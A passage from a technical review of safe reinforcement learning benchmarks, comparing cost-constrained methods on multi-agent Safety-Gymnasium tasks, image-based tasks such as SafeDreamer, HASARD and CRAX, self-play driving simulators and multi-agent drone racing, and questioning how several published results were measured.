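MAPPO probably had a low cost on Humanoid because it hadn't learned to run as fast as HAPPO, another unconstrained method. HAPPO earned 2.79 times MAPPO's reward there and incurred 17 times the permitted cost, so MAPPO's low cost doesn't show that the task is safer. The constrained methods therefore look better on Humanoid when measured against MAPPO's reward than they would against HAPPO's.

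Some of the lost reward is due to the speed limit itself rather than any failure of the constrained methods. MAPPO earns its reward by running at speeds that the limit forbids, so even a perfect constrained method would earn less. Ji and colleagues don't report the highest reward a robot could earn within the limit, so the size of this unavoidable loss is unknown.

### One controller compared with several

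The same appendix has results for the same six robots with a single controller. Comparing these with the multi-agent results gives a rough idea of the effect of dividing control among several controllers. The table shows raw costs, and the cost limit is 25.

| Robot | CPO, one controller | MACPO, several | PPO-Lagrangian, one controller | MAPPO-Lagrangian, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14.10 | 3.39 (two), 0.17 (four) | 5.43 | 0.00 (two), 0.00 (four) |
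| HalfCheetah | 5.68 | 32.06 (two), 9.33 (six) | 0.00 | 0.33 (two), 0.61 (six) |
| Hopper | 12.12 | 25.78 (three) | 22.30 | 0.00 (three) |
| Humanoid | 0.22 | 32.50 (two) | 18.95 | 21.00 (two) |
| Walker2d | 20.15 | 30.22 (two) | 4.90 | 0.33 (two) |
| Swimmer | 20.46 | 20.83 (two) | 27.68 | 59.73 (two) |

CPO kept to the limit with all six robots. Its multi-agent counterpart broke the limit with four of them, so dividing the control may have exposed a weakness that didn't appear in single-controller tests. By contrast, the Lagrangian methods had lower costs with several controllers than with one on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but much higher costs on Swimmer.

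The number of controllers doesn't explain MACPO's violations either. MACPO exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah with two controllers but stayed within it with six, even though the theoretical bound gets looser with each added controller.

The comparison isn't controlled. The multi-agent runs used half as much data per update and different neural networks, and Safety-Gymnasium's developers set speed thresholds separately for the divided robots. MACPO also did better in a later rerun. *Co2PO* reports an average final cost of 6.94 for MACPO over its velocity tasks, although the costs varied widely between tasks.

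Whatever the cause, these violations occur when the agents fail to coordinate one body under a speed limit. *Co2PO* describes the velocity tasks as demanding because the agents share a space, but the tasks can't test whether separate robots learn to avoid each other.

These 8 tasks are also the only multi-agent evidence in the original paper. Ji and colleagues analysed 54 environments: these 8, 40 single-robot navigation tasks and 6 single-robot velocity tasks. They did not include the two-handed tasks the paper also introduces.

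### MultiGoal results that don't add up

MultiGoal, where two robots cross the same floor to reach different goals, would be a more natural place to look for interaction hazards. The robots can collide, but Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists no cost for these collisions. Published results are scarce, and those in *Co2PO* are hard to interpret.

*Co2PO* compares its method with four others over three random seeds. Its main measure is the feasible return, the highest average reward among training checkpoints where the average cost was within the limit. The table gives the averages for MultiGoal.

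| Method | Uses cost in training | Feasible return |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | No | 13.00 |
| Co2PO | Yes | 10.00 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 7.09 |
| MAPPO | No | 3.38 |
| MACPO | Yes | 0.69 |

According to the accompanying text, no method met the cost limit in any MultiGoal setting. If so, there were no compliant checkpoints, and these figures should not exist. Elsewhere, however, the same paper mentions one MultiGoal environment where the limit could be met, and reports an improvement of 2.91 over MAPPO-Lagrangian there, which is the difference between the two averages in the table.

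The figures may come from MultiGoal's easiest level, which has no obstacles and no costs. Every checkpoint would then meet the cost limit automatically, and HAPPO's first place would be unsurprising because it ignores costs. Alternatively, some early checkpoints may have had low costs because the robots had barely learned to move. Something similar must have happened on the velocity tasks, where MAPPO has a feasible return of 866 even though its final cost averaged 525. Neither explanation fits the statement that no method ever brought its costs down to the limit.

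The costs would be weak evidence of how the agents interact, because *Co2PO* averages cost over the agents at each step before summing over the episode. With two robots and a limit of 25, one robot could incur a cost of 50 in every episode while the other incurs none, and the pair would still meet the limit.

Co2PO's warning messages depend on the same costs, because the network that triggers them is trained to predict when an agent's cost will exceed a threshold. If the documented costs are complete, two robots on a collision course would trigger no warning unless a hazard or a vase were nearby.

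Experimenters could improve the MultiGoal experiments fairly easily by logging contacts between the robots separately, without changing the cost, and publishing the counts with each robot's total cost. A high contact count alongside a low cost would reveal contacts that the current figures leave out.

### Corridors, pegs and hands

Gu and colleagues built their own test suites for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian before Safety-Gymnasium existed. They built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite first, then Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym. The project page for *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, a 2023 article by Gu, Kuba and colleagues, describes how cost is counted in the tasks of all three suites.

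| Task | What the agents control | What adds a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Parts of one robot | Coming within 1.8 m of a corridor wall, or toppling over |
| HalfCheetah | Parts of one robot | Coming within 9 m of a moving bomb |
| ManyAgent Ant | Parts of a chain of linked ants | Coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppling over |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | Two arms | Bringing a badly aligned peg too close to marked red areas |
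| ShadowHandOver | Two hands in fixed positions | Not given as a formula; one finger has a limited range of motion |

In the first three tasks, the agents can't collide because they are parts of the same robot. They can still harm one another in a limited sense, since the whole robot may topple if the front legs push at the wrong moment, which counts toward the cost. Toppling is a more obvious failure of coordination than running too fast, because legs that each move sensibly can still make the robot fall. The bombs in HalfCheetah move, but the page doesn't describe them as reacting to the robot, so they are closer to gremlins than to other drivers.

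The peg-in-hole task comes closest to counting harm between agents. In the standard Robosuite version, one arm holds the peg and the other holds a plate with the hole. If the red areas are on that plate, the cost depends on how both arms move, so the arm holding the peg could incur a cost even if it moved carefully, because the other arm swung the plate into the peg. That would be an interaction hazard, although the arms share a goal. The rule doesn't mention collisions between the arms themselves.

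The hand-over task doesn't count a bad throw as a cost, and neither do the versions in Safety-Gymnasium. The controllers in FreightFranka, Safety-Gymnasium's warehouse task, might be able to obstruct or strike one another, but the task's overview gives no cost rule or results.

Gu and colleagues conclude that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian consistently satisfy the safety constraints in the MuJoCo and Robosuite suites, but their published demonstrations are mixed. On the code page for *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, they label a MAPPO-Lagrangian run unsafe and a MACPO run safe on the ManyAgent Ant task with two agents. On the later project page, they label a MAPPO-Lagrangian run safe on a task of the same name. The corridors may differ, since the project page describes two, one with straight walls and one with walls that bend by 30 degrees. The constraints also limit an average,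 so a single video is weak evidence of whether they are met.

### Keeping robots apart by rule

Some navigation experiments with separate bodies avoid the problem by preventing collisions outright. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned policy with a planner and tested the combination in their own environments. They first trained one agent to reach nearby goals and to estimate how far away any destination is and how dangerous it is to reach. The method uses these estimates to connect places the agent has visited into a map, then removes connections that look too long or dangerous.

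A planner then finds a route for each agent separately. If two routes put agents at the same point at the same time, the planner forbids one agent from being there then and looks for another route for it. It repeats this until no conflicts remain. While following their routes, agents also wait whenever another agent is close by.

On the hardest maps of a simple two-dimensional task, all 20 agents reached their goals, with an average cost of 8.36. A planner that ignored cost when choosing routes also got every agent to its goal, but with an average cost of 11.96. On medium-difficulty maps, both methods had a 98% success rate with 20 agents, so waiting evidently didn't cause many deadlocks.

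The costs come from dangerous regions of the map, not from the other agents. Since the planner and the waiting rule are meant to stop agents from meeting, the results can't show whether the agents would have learned to avoid each other. Feng and colleagues also tried two standard multi-agent learning methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, but left them out of the comparison because they failed to get several agents to their goals. This removed the runs where interaction failures were most likely to appear. Still, a rule that keeps robots apart may well be the better choice for someone running a fleet.

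### Which version of Safety-Gymnasium?

Papers that name only "Safety-Gymnasium" may not all use the same multi-agent tasks. The original paper, by Ji and colleagues (2023), describes velocity tasks that divide a robot's body among agents and tasks with two hands, but it doesn't list MultiGoal or report results for it.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, part of an online index of open-source software, version 1.0.0 brought the first multi-agent tasks into the main code. Version 1.2.0 added FreightFranka and updated the multi-agent environments "for the interaction of multiple agents". MultiGoal does not appear by name in the notes, but this update is the most likely one to have added it. The listing's dates are too approximate to establish whether the release came before or after the paper.

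Ji and colleagues list MultiGoal among the supported tasks in their code's README. According to the same README, versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 were too large for PyPI, the index from which Python's standard installer downloads packages, so users have to install them by hand. The standard install command would therefore have supplied an older version, probably without MultiGoal.

The README's warning may be out of date. The index that hosts a copy of the README shows 13 versions of the package on PyPI but only 12 releases of the code, so the developers may have uploaded the missing versions later without removing the warning. PyPI's own list of versions would confirm whether they did.

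A paper's results are hard to reproduce or compare unless it states which version of Safety-Gymnasium the researchers used and how they installed it. *Co2PO*'s description of its benchmarks mentions Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO, the accompanying library of algorithms, but gives no version. The 1.2.0 update may have changed more than MultiGoal, since its note refers to the multi-agent environments in general. Researchers should therefore rerun at least one old baseline in their installed version before comparing new velocity results with the 2023 table.

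## Experiments with camera images in place of sensor readings

According to MultiGoal's documentation, its lidar doesn't show one robot where the other is. A camera would, if the other robot were in front of it. But lidar also sorts objects by type and measures their distance, which a learner using images has to do itself. If that learner breaks a cost limit, the cause may be poor vision rather than poor handling of the limit.

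### What an image leaves the learner to work out

The 48 lidar readings in the single-robot Goal task are sorted by kind of object. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, none of which is labelled by kind of object.

The learner has to judge distance largely from apparent size. If a camera of this resolution has a 90-degree field of view, an object straight ahead spans about

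width in pixels = 32 × width of object / distance

An obstacle 0.2 metres wide spans 3.2 pixels at 2 metres and 2.1 pixels at 3 metres, so the extra metre narrows it by only about one pixel. At 1 metre it spans 6.4 pixels, the same as an obstacle twice as wide at 2 metres. To tell these two apart, the learner has to recognise the object or use other clues, such as where the obstacle meets the floor.

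A single camera also misses whatever is behind another object or behind the robot. Lidar readings cover every direction and have a separate channel for each kind of object, so a vase can't hide a hazard. The simulator calculates the cost from the true positions, so a robot that reverses into a hazard incurs a cost at every step there, even if its camera shows an empty floor.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, treats learning from images as a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. The reward, cost and limit work as in the fully observable case, but the agent observes only part of the state. The best action can then depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. For example, an agent may need to remember a hazard it has just turned away from, and it needs at least two frames to see how fast something is moving.

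### Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks

Safety-Gymnasium has a separate set of vision tasks: the Building tasks, Race, FormulaOne and the Fading tasks. Ji and colleagues designed the scenes to look more realistic than the simple geometric shapes of Safety Gym. The agent can receive colour images alone or with a depth value for every pixel. With depth values, the agent doesn't have to judge distance from the image, but it must still recognise objects.

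In the first level of FormulaOne, the agent drives around a racetrack to a goal while avoiding barriers and the fences along the track. Each episode starts at one of seven checkpoints, chosen at random. In the Fading tasks, objects disappear from view, so the agent has to remember where they were. An agent without memory could fail these tasks even if it handled costs well.

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues describe all the tasks in the set as navigation tasks, in which the agent must reach a target without collisions. They also say that the tasks are essentially two-dimensional, because nothing moves vertically, and that the hazards either stay still or follow predetermined paths.

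The baseline results from Ji and colleagues all come from learners with vector observations, so they don't cover the vision tasks. Huang and colleagues later published FormulaOne results for SafeDreamer and for DreamerV3, the unconstrained method that SafeDreamer extends.

### How SafeDreamer learns from images

SafeDreamer's world model first compresses each image into a short code. It uses this code and a running summary of earlier frames and actions to predict the next code and reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost. Training compares these outputs with what actually happened. Because the model has to predict cost, training encourages it to keep track of a hazard that covers only a few pixels.

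Huang and colleagues tested several ways of using the model. The version they used for driving trains a policy on imagined sequences. Another version plans before every action. It imagines about 500 sequences of 15 steps and estimates the cost of a whole episode from each:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over 15 steps / 15) × episode length

If enough sequences fall below the limit, the planner keeps those with the highest expected reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest estimated cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds, it carries out only the first action of the final plan.

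The cost limit in these experiments was 2, far stricter than the usual 25. With an episode length of 1,000, a 15-step plan with one unsafe step has an estimated cost of 1 / 15 × 1,000, or about 67, so the planner avoids it if it can. But the estimate also magnifies small errors, so if the model wrongly predicts a cost of 0.003 per step on an empty floor, the estimate is 3 and even a safe plan exceeds the limit. Huang and colleagues gave this kind of error as their reason for not setting the limit to zero.

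SafeDreamer was tested on five of Safety-Gymnasium's ordinary Goal, Button and Push tasks, with images in place of lidar. The robot had forward and rear views, which reduced its blind area. Each method had five training runs of 2 million steps.

The version of SafeDreamer that trains on imagined sequences earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also uses a world model, with 94.3% less cost. On the easier Goal task and the box-pushing task, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward while keeping the cost close to zero. The rewards matter because a robot could usually keep its cost at zero by standing still, even without camera images.

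The comparison with earlier methods may somewhat overstate SafeDreamer's advantage. Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2 for LAMBDA and for Safe SLAC, another image-based method, but kept most of the methods' other settings, which may not suit such a strict limit. The comparison with DreamerV3 is better controlled because SafeDreamer extends the same basic design.

They also compared the two on FormulaOne and on Car-Racing, a simple driving game seen from above, where each step with a skidding wheel has a cost of 1.

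| Task | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |

On FormulaOne, SafeDreamer lost 21% of the reward but cut the cost by more than 99%. DreamerV3, the same kind of model, had already learned the task from images, so the drop in cost is good evidence that SafeDreamer's constraint handling works. On Car-Racing, SafeDreamer lost less than 2% of the reward, so most of the skidding was evidently unnecessary.

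The navigation tasks were difficult for reasons besides vision. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator in place of a learned model, so it predicted object positions without error. It still struggled to stay safe in the Button task, which has moving gremlins. They attribute this to the planner looking only 15 steps ahead, with no estimate of costs beyond that.

### HASARD and what simple navigation leaves out

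HASARD argues that existing 3D vision benchmarks test only simple navigation. Its own tasks are meant to also make an agent plan, judge heights and distances, remember what it has seen and predict where things will be a moment later.

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying weapons back to the start | Carrying more than the weight limit |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up harmful items |
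| Collateral Damage | Hitting distant enemies with rockets | Killing neutral characters |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Touching lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending into a cave | Injuries from falling |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Killing neutral characters or injuring itself |

The agent sees the game through first-person images of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. An episode lasts 2,100 steps, or one minute of play. Each task has three difficulty levels, and the higher ones often add new elements as well as changing numerical settings. In Remedy Rush, for example, the lights go out periodically at the two harder levels. The agent must then remember where the items were, wait, or find night-vision goggles that turn the whole image green.

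In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to judge the depth of a drop from a flat image while looking down. A fall of up to 96 units is harmless, and each further unit removes 0.1 health points. A drop of 192 units, the average distance between rows of pillars at Level 2, therefore has a cost of 9.6.

HASARD (Tomilin et al.) compares six methods, each trained for 500 million steps with five random seeds. They are ordinary PPO, reward shaping, two Lagrangian versions, PPO-Sauté, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations, and P3O, which penalises costs above the limit. The table gives their results for Collateral Damage, where reward is the number of enemies killed in an episode and cost is the number of neutral characters killed.

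| Method | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 78.61 | 41.06 | 53.58 | 61.13 | 34.86 | 84.44 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 68.71 | 24.04 | 21.86 | 8.19 | 3.93 | 1.35 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 29.09 | 5.61 | 18.87 | 5.61 | 12.22 | 5.29 |
| PPO, PID Lagrangian | 43.27 | 5.03 | 27.23 | 5.12 | 14.51 | 4.97 |
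| PPO-Sauté | 26.08 | 7.09 | 6.37 | 3.21 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| P3O | 46.52 | 5.97 | 27.41 | 5.12 | 13.57 | 4.12 |

The constrained agents fired fewer rockets and also killed fewer neutral characters for every enemy they killed. At Level 1, ordinary PPO killed 0.52 neutral characters per enemy, and the PID Lagrangian agent killed 0.12. At Level 3, the figures were 2.42 and 0.34. Both agents saw the same kind of images, so the constrained one must have learned to choose its shots more carefully, and it could evidently tell neutral characters from enemies well enough to do this.

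Reward shaping gave much less predictable results. It allowed 24 neutral deaths at Level 1 but hardly scored at Level 3, while the two Lagrangian methods stayed near a cost of 5 throughout. The developers consider the PID version arguably the most effective across the benchmark.

Two other experiments changed what the agents could see. The first, in Armament Burden, replaced the normal image with one that showed each type of object in a fixed colour. The PID Lagrangian agent's reward rose by 21% at Level 2, at a similar cost. The second, in Precipice Plunge, added a depth value to each pixel, and ordinary PPO's reward rose by 34%. The first experiment is more useful for studying constraints because the agent had a cost limit and only its input changed. At least part of its earlier shortfall in reward therefore came from difficulty reading the image.

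Training order made an even larger difference. At Level 3 of Remedy Rush, a PID Lagrangian agent trained for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.65, while an agent that spent 100 million steps on each level in turn earned 18.82. The second agent's cost was also higher, at 4.90 compared with 3.89, but close to this method's usual cost on the task. The agent trained only at Level 3 had probably not learned enough of the task to use its full cost allowance, so its low reward is weak evidence of how much reward the cost limit rules out.

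### CRAX, with and without images

CRAX allows a more direct comparison because its tasks run with either vector observations or images. In the 2026 experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and three constrained methods for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The constrained methods were PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, P3O and the trust-region method FOCOPS. Each learned from vector observations or from 64-by-64-pixel images, taken by a camera either on the agent or outside it.

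On the three navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Circle), every method earned less reward with the agent's own camera than with vector observations, and even less with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block in Push with the outside camera. Results also varied more between seeds with images, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the cost limit of 25, especially with the outside camera.

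The outside camera was worse even though it can show what is behind the agent. One possible reason is that the agent has to find itself in the image and work out which way it is facing before it can use anything else in it. With the agent's own camera, an obstacle on the left of the image is on the agent's left.

On the other five tasks, no method, including ordinary PPO, learned a meaningful policy from images. In four of these tasks, the agent controls a walking body. A humanoid must stay below a speed limit in one task and crouch under a height limit in another, a two-legged walker must not step on hazards, and a six-legged robot must keep some feet off the ground. The fifth task uses a two-jointed arm.

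Vector observations include these agents' joint positions and speeds. A single image doesn't show how fast the joints are moving or whether the agent is running above a speed limit. Having only that image would make the walking tasks very hard even without a cost limit. But the difficulty of controlling a complicated body can't fully explain the failures, because learning also failed on the arm, which has only two controls.

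Two of the five tasks wouldn't have tested constraint handling much anyway. On the easiest levels of the crouching task and the walker's task, ordinary PPO stays within the cost limit even with vector observations, so a learner doesn't have to give anything up to meet it.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that safe learning from images remains an open challenge in CRAX. This doesn't contradict SafeDreamer's results. CRAX's Goal task has more obstacles than Safety-Gymnasium's, and CRAX's developers didn't test any methods with world models. SafeDreamer's robots also had front and rear views. A world model may well explain the difference in results, but nobody can tell from these experiments because the tasks, cameras and training lengths all differ.

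### Telling poor vision from poor constraint handling

The failures on CRAX's five other tasks show why an image-based test needs an unconstrained learner for comparison. If ordinary PPO can't learn a task from images, a constrained method's failure on it suggests a problem with perception or learning, and is little evidence of how the method would handle the limit if it could do the task.

A useful comparison covers an unconstrained and a constrained learner, each tested separately with lidar and with images. The figures below are invented and use a cost limit of 25.

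| Learner and input | First case: reward, cost | Second case: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, lidar | 30, 60 | 30, 60 |
| Constrained, lidar | 24, 20 | 24, 20 |
| Unconstrained, images | 27, 60 | 2, 8 |
| Constrained, images | 9, 45 | 1, 4 |

In the first case, the unconstrained learner does nearly as well with images as with lidar, but the constrained learner loses most of its reward and breaks the limit, so the switch to images hurts the constrained method in particular. In the second case, both learners stay within the limit because neither gets far enough to meet many hazards. Reporting only the constrained learner's cost would make the second case look like a success.

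CRAX has all four parts for its three navigation tasks. Ordinary PPO also lost reward with images, so some of the decline was unrelated to constraints. But the constrained methods also kept to the limit less reliably.

In many of these tasks, even an agent that sees nothing can keep its cost low by staying where it is, so poor vision alone can't fully explain why a method exceeds the cost limit. One possible reason is that the method underestimates the cost of moving because it can't predict costs well from images.

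An experimenter could test this explanation in CRAX, where the network that chooses actions (the policy) can receive different observations from the networks that estimate reward and cost. The policy would receive images, and the other networks would receive vector observations. If the agent then stayed within the limit, poor estimates from images were probably the problem. If it still exceeded the limit, the more likely cause would be the policy or how the method sets its penalty.

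### Whether anything in view reacts

Hardly any of the moving objects in these image-based tests respond to the agent. The gremlins in SafeDreamer's Button task, which are moving obstacles, follow a set pattern. CRAX's image experiment used only the easiest levels of its navigation tasks, where the hazards don't move.

HASARD's characters move more. In Detonator's Dilemma, each neutral character walks towards one of seven points and gets a new random destination every five seconds. In Collateral Damage, the neutral characters wander slowly at random, and the enemies run between fixed areas on the left and right. The agent's rockets take time to arrive, so it has to aim at where a target will be. These movement rules don't depend on what the agent does, so a neutral character doesn't run away when the agent aims at a barrel beside it.

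In SafeDreamer's MetaDrive experiment, the agent had a first-person view of reactive traffic but also received vector observations, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could learn to handle other cars from images alone.

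## Comparisons that test whether other agents cause the failures

Richer benchmarks differ from simpler ones in many ways. A robot on the Goal task crosses a flat floor, while a car on MetaDrive's roundabout shares the road with 39 other cars, follows curved lanes, takes time to stop and earns a different reward. Any of these differences could explain a lower success rate for the car. A fair test of whether traffic is the cause changes only the traffic and keeps the driver, the road and the scoring the same.

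A few recent studies come close to this, but most of them don't use constrained reinforcement learning. They penalize the learner for crashing but set no cost limit. Kamran, Simão and colleagues applied constrained reinforcement learning to driving under different traffic dynamics in a 2022 paper. Tomilin and colleagues cite that paper in support of writing safety requirements as explicit constraints.

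### One driver in several kinds of traffic

The driving simulator nuPlan offers a simple version of this comparison. It builds 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded real driving and gives control of one car to a planner, the program under test. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes nuPlan's two kinds of traffic. In one, all other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. In the other, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the braking formula that MetaDrive's scripted cars also use. The simulator scores the planner from 0 to 100 in the same way for both.

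Some planners score about the same in replayed traffic and IDM traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports a planner trained by reinforcement learning that scored 93.87 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with IDM traffic. Two effects may partly cancel, because IDM cars brake for the planner but also behave less like the people in the recordings. IDM traffic may also favour planners that extend IDM, such as the rule-based PDM-Closed, which scored 10 points more in that traffic than the best open-source learned planner.

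*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with cars controlled by a learned model of human driving. The table gives two drivers' scores on randomly chosen scenes and on hard ones.

| Driver | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

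The first row is more informative because the car there repeats the path that a human once drove. Its own driving is identical in both kinds of traffic, yet its score differs by 17 to 18 points, so the other cars must account for the difference. IDM cars can only speed up or slow down along their lane, and in one published example an IDM car forces its way through a junction where the learned car yields.

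Changing the type of traffic can also change which driver ranks higher. On the random scenes, Diffusion-Planner beat the recorded human by 7 points in IDM traffic but lost by 6 in learned traffic. However, the nuPlan score combines several aspects of driving, so these figures don't show how many collisions the traffic caused.

### Drivers that learned among copies of themselves

In self-play, every car in training runs a copy of the same policy, so the other cars improve along with it. The shared networks in MetaDrive's multi-agent scenes work this way, but researchers now train on far more experience. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed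 about once every 30 minutes. Gigaflow was driving among copies of itself, so its figure doesn't establish how well the policy would drive among drivers it hasn't trained with.

Sisask and colleagues trained self-play drivers on a map of Tartu in Estonia, then tested them among scripted cars in two other simulators, CARLA and Waymax. In CARLA, some drivers pulled out to pass a slower car while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, and the trip ended. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures that the researchers examined, the driver moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. The researchers conclude that the drivers relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

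The roads changed along with the traffic, so they may also have contributed to the failures, though other agents remain a plausible cause. Some cars in CARLA stopped in the middle of tight turns that they had room to complete, probably because the training map had few such turns. About a third of the Waymax failures involved hitting the edge of the road.

On the Tartu map, Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, even though the side-road car had a stop line in front of it. Hiding the stop lines from the drivers changed the outcome of only one encounter. The drivers had evidently learned their own convention for who goes first, which works as long as both cars follow it. A side-road driver that follows this convention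 could be dangerous around someone who expects to have priority.

The same training run also contains something close to a randomised experiment on partners. Each car drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for its collision penalty, so some cars tried hard to avoid collisions and others hardly cared. The simulator also varied each car's tyre grip, steering and acceleration at random, so careful and reckless cars shouldn't differ systematically in these. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If the weights are evenly spread, the share of pairs that include at least one such car is

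1 − 0.9² = 0.19

so 19% of pairs produced about half the collisions. Pairs with a reckless car therefore collided roughly four times as often as the rest. The other car's weight made little difference, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that there is only so much one driver can do.

This is good evidence that a careful driver's risk depends on its partner's policy. The size of the effect is less certain. A collision ended the trip only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5, so a reckless car could drive on and crash again, adding to its share of the total. The counts also come from the last tenth of training, when the drivers' actions still included random variation.

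### Changing the partners in training as well

Testing one driver in several kinds of traffic shows how it copes with each, but doesn't show whether training with different partners would have helped. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) varied the partners in both training and testing. Its scenes last 9 seconds and start from real positions in Waymo's recordings. A driver earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

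Some of the drivers learned in plain self-play, over the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. Others were also penalized during training for straying too far from a policy that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. A third group learned alone among replayed human traffic. The table gives the percentage of test episodes with a collision.

| Trained with | Tested with copies | Tested with replayed humans, all collisions | Tested with replayed humans, at-fault collisions |
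|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Copies, plus 30 minutes of human data | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Replayed humans | 0.8–1.2 | – | 0.2–0.3 |

Both the plain self-play drivers and the replay-trained drivers did better with the partners they had trained with, as one would expect if drivers learn habits that suit particular partners. Part of the increase in collisions for the self-play drivers comes from the replays themselves, because a recorded car won't brake in response to the driver and can hit it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions separately.

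They also take the replay-trained drivers' higher collision rate among copies as a sign that training with reactive, changing partners makes a driver more robust. The table only weakly supports this. Plain self-play drivers had the same kind of partners throughout training and still collided in 1.0% of episodes among copies, which is within the range for the replay-trained drivers, though that range may include only at-fault collisions. Only the drivers with human data did clearly better, and the data could be the reason.

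Under the at-fault rule, a driver is at fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the driver was moving towards it. The rule therefore misses some interaction hazards, such as a driver cutting in sharply and being hit from behind. Researchers who want to detect aggressive merging also need the full collision count.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested drivers on the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. Plain self-play drivers collided in 8.7% of runs with replayed traffic and 7.6% with IDM traffic, so it made little difference whether the other cars could react. The number of training scenes mattered much more. Drivers trained on 10 scenes instead of 50,000 collided in 50.1% of runs with replayed traffic and 46.6% with IDM traffic. If an experiment changed the roads and the traffic together, researchers could easily mistake the effect of unfamiliar roads for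 an effect of the other drivers.

### Racing drones

Drone racing is the clearest example of a policy that works with one set of partners and fails with another. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) report that multi-agent training halved collisions compared with single-agent training. The drones race through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second, and a collision normally ends the race for those involved. The training method encourages safety through penalties in the reward and sets no cost limit.

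The drones in this comparison had the same simulated physics, the same track and, unless stated otherwise, the same training settings. But the drones that trained alone had no input showing where their opponents were, so the comparison changed both whether the drones trained with others and what they observed.

The claimed 50% reduction in crashes is based on simulated races between copies of the same policy, with one to eight drones per race. The average crash rate was 23.30% for the multi-agent policy and 77.99% for the drones that trained alone, a reduction of 70% rather than 50%. But the test was almost impossible for the drones that trained alone, because they couldn't see one another and copies of one policy choose the same racing line. In races of four, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. The result mainly confirms that drones need to see their opponents.

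Another result from the same study isolates the effect of the partners much better. In one form of training, four drones learned together, each with its own network and able to observe the others. They avoided collisions almost perfectly when racing the partners they had trained with, because they had settled on racing lines that fitted together. When Geles and colleagues raced each of these policies against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average. The policy, track and sensors hadn't changed, but a drone that had learned to go left because its partners went right was now racing three others that also went left.

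Copies of such a policy are unusually difficult partners for it because they all try to fly exactly the same line, so other unfamiliar partners might cause fewer crashes. The measure also counts drones that hit a gate. Even so, testing with only the original partners would have made these policies look very safe.

To avoid this problem, Geles and colleagues trained their main policy against a varied "league" of opponents. Three quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the learner. Otherwise they came from a pool of 20 other policies, four of which ignored their opponents. The resulting drones completed about 90% of the course in races between four copies and 56% in races between eight. In mixed races, they finished more reliably than any other type and were only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than the drones that trained alone. However, some of the opponents in those races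 had been trained in the same ways as policies in the league pool, so they were more familiar to the league policy than to its rivals.

The tests with people were small. One pilot, a five-time Swiss champion, flew five races against a single autonomous drone and four against three. He used a normal first-person video feed, while the autonomous drones received every competitor's position from a motion-capture system. His drone made contact with an autonomous drone once in the one-on-one races and not at all in the others. He raced only against the league policy, so the races don't show whether drones that trained alone would have hit his more often.

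The pilot finished all ten of his trials alone on the track, but against one drone he completed only 53% of the course on average. Racing the drone led him to crash even without contact between them. Geles and colleagues observed that he usually fell behind, took more risks to catch up, and often hit a gate or lost control.

### Disturbing what some agents observe

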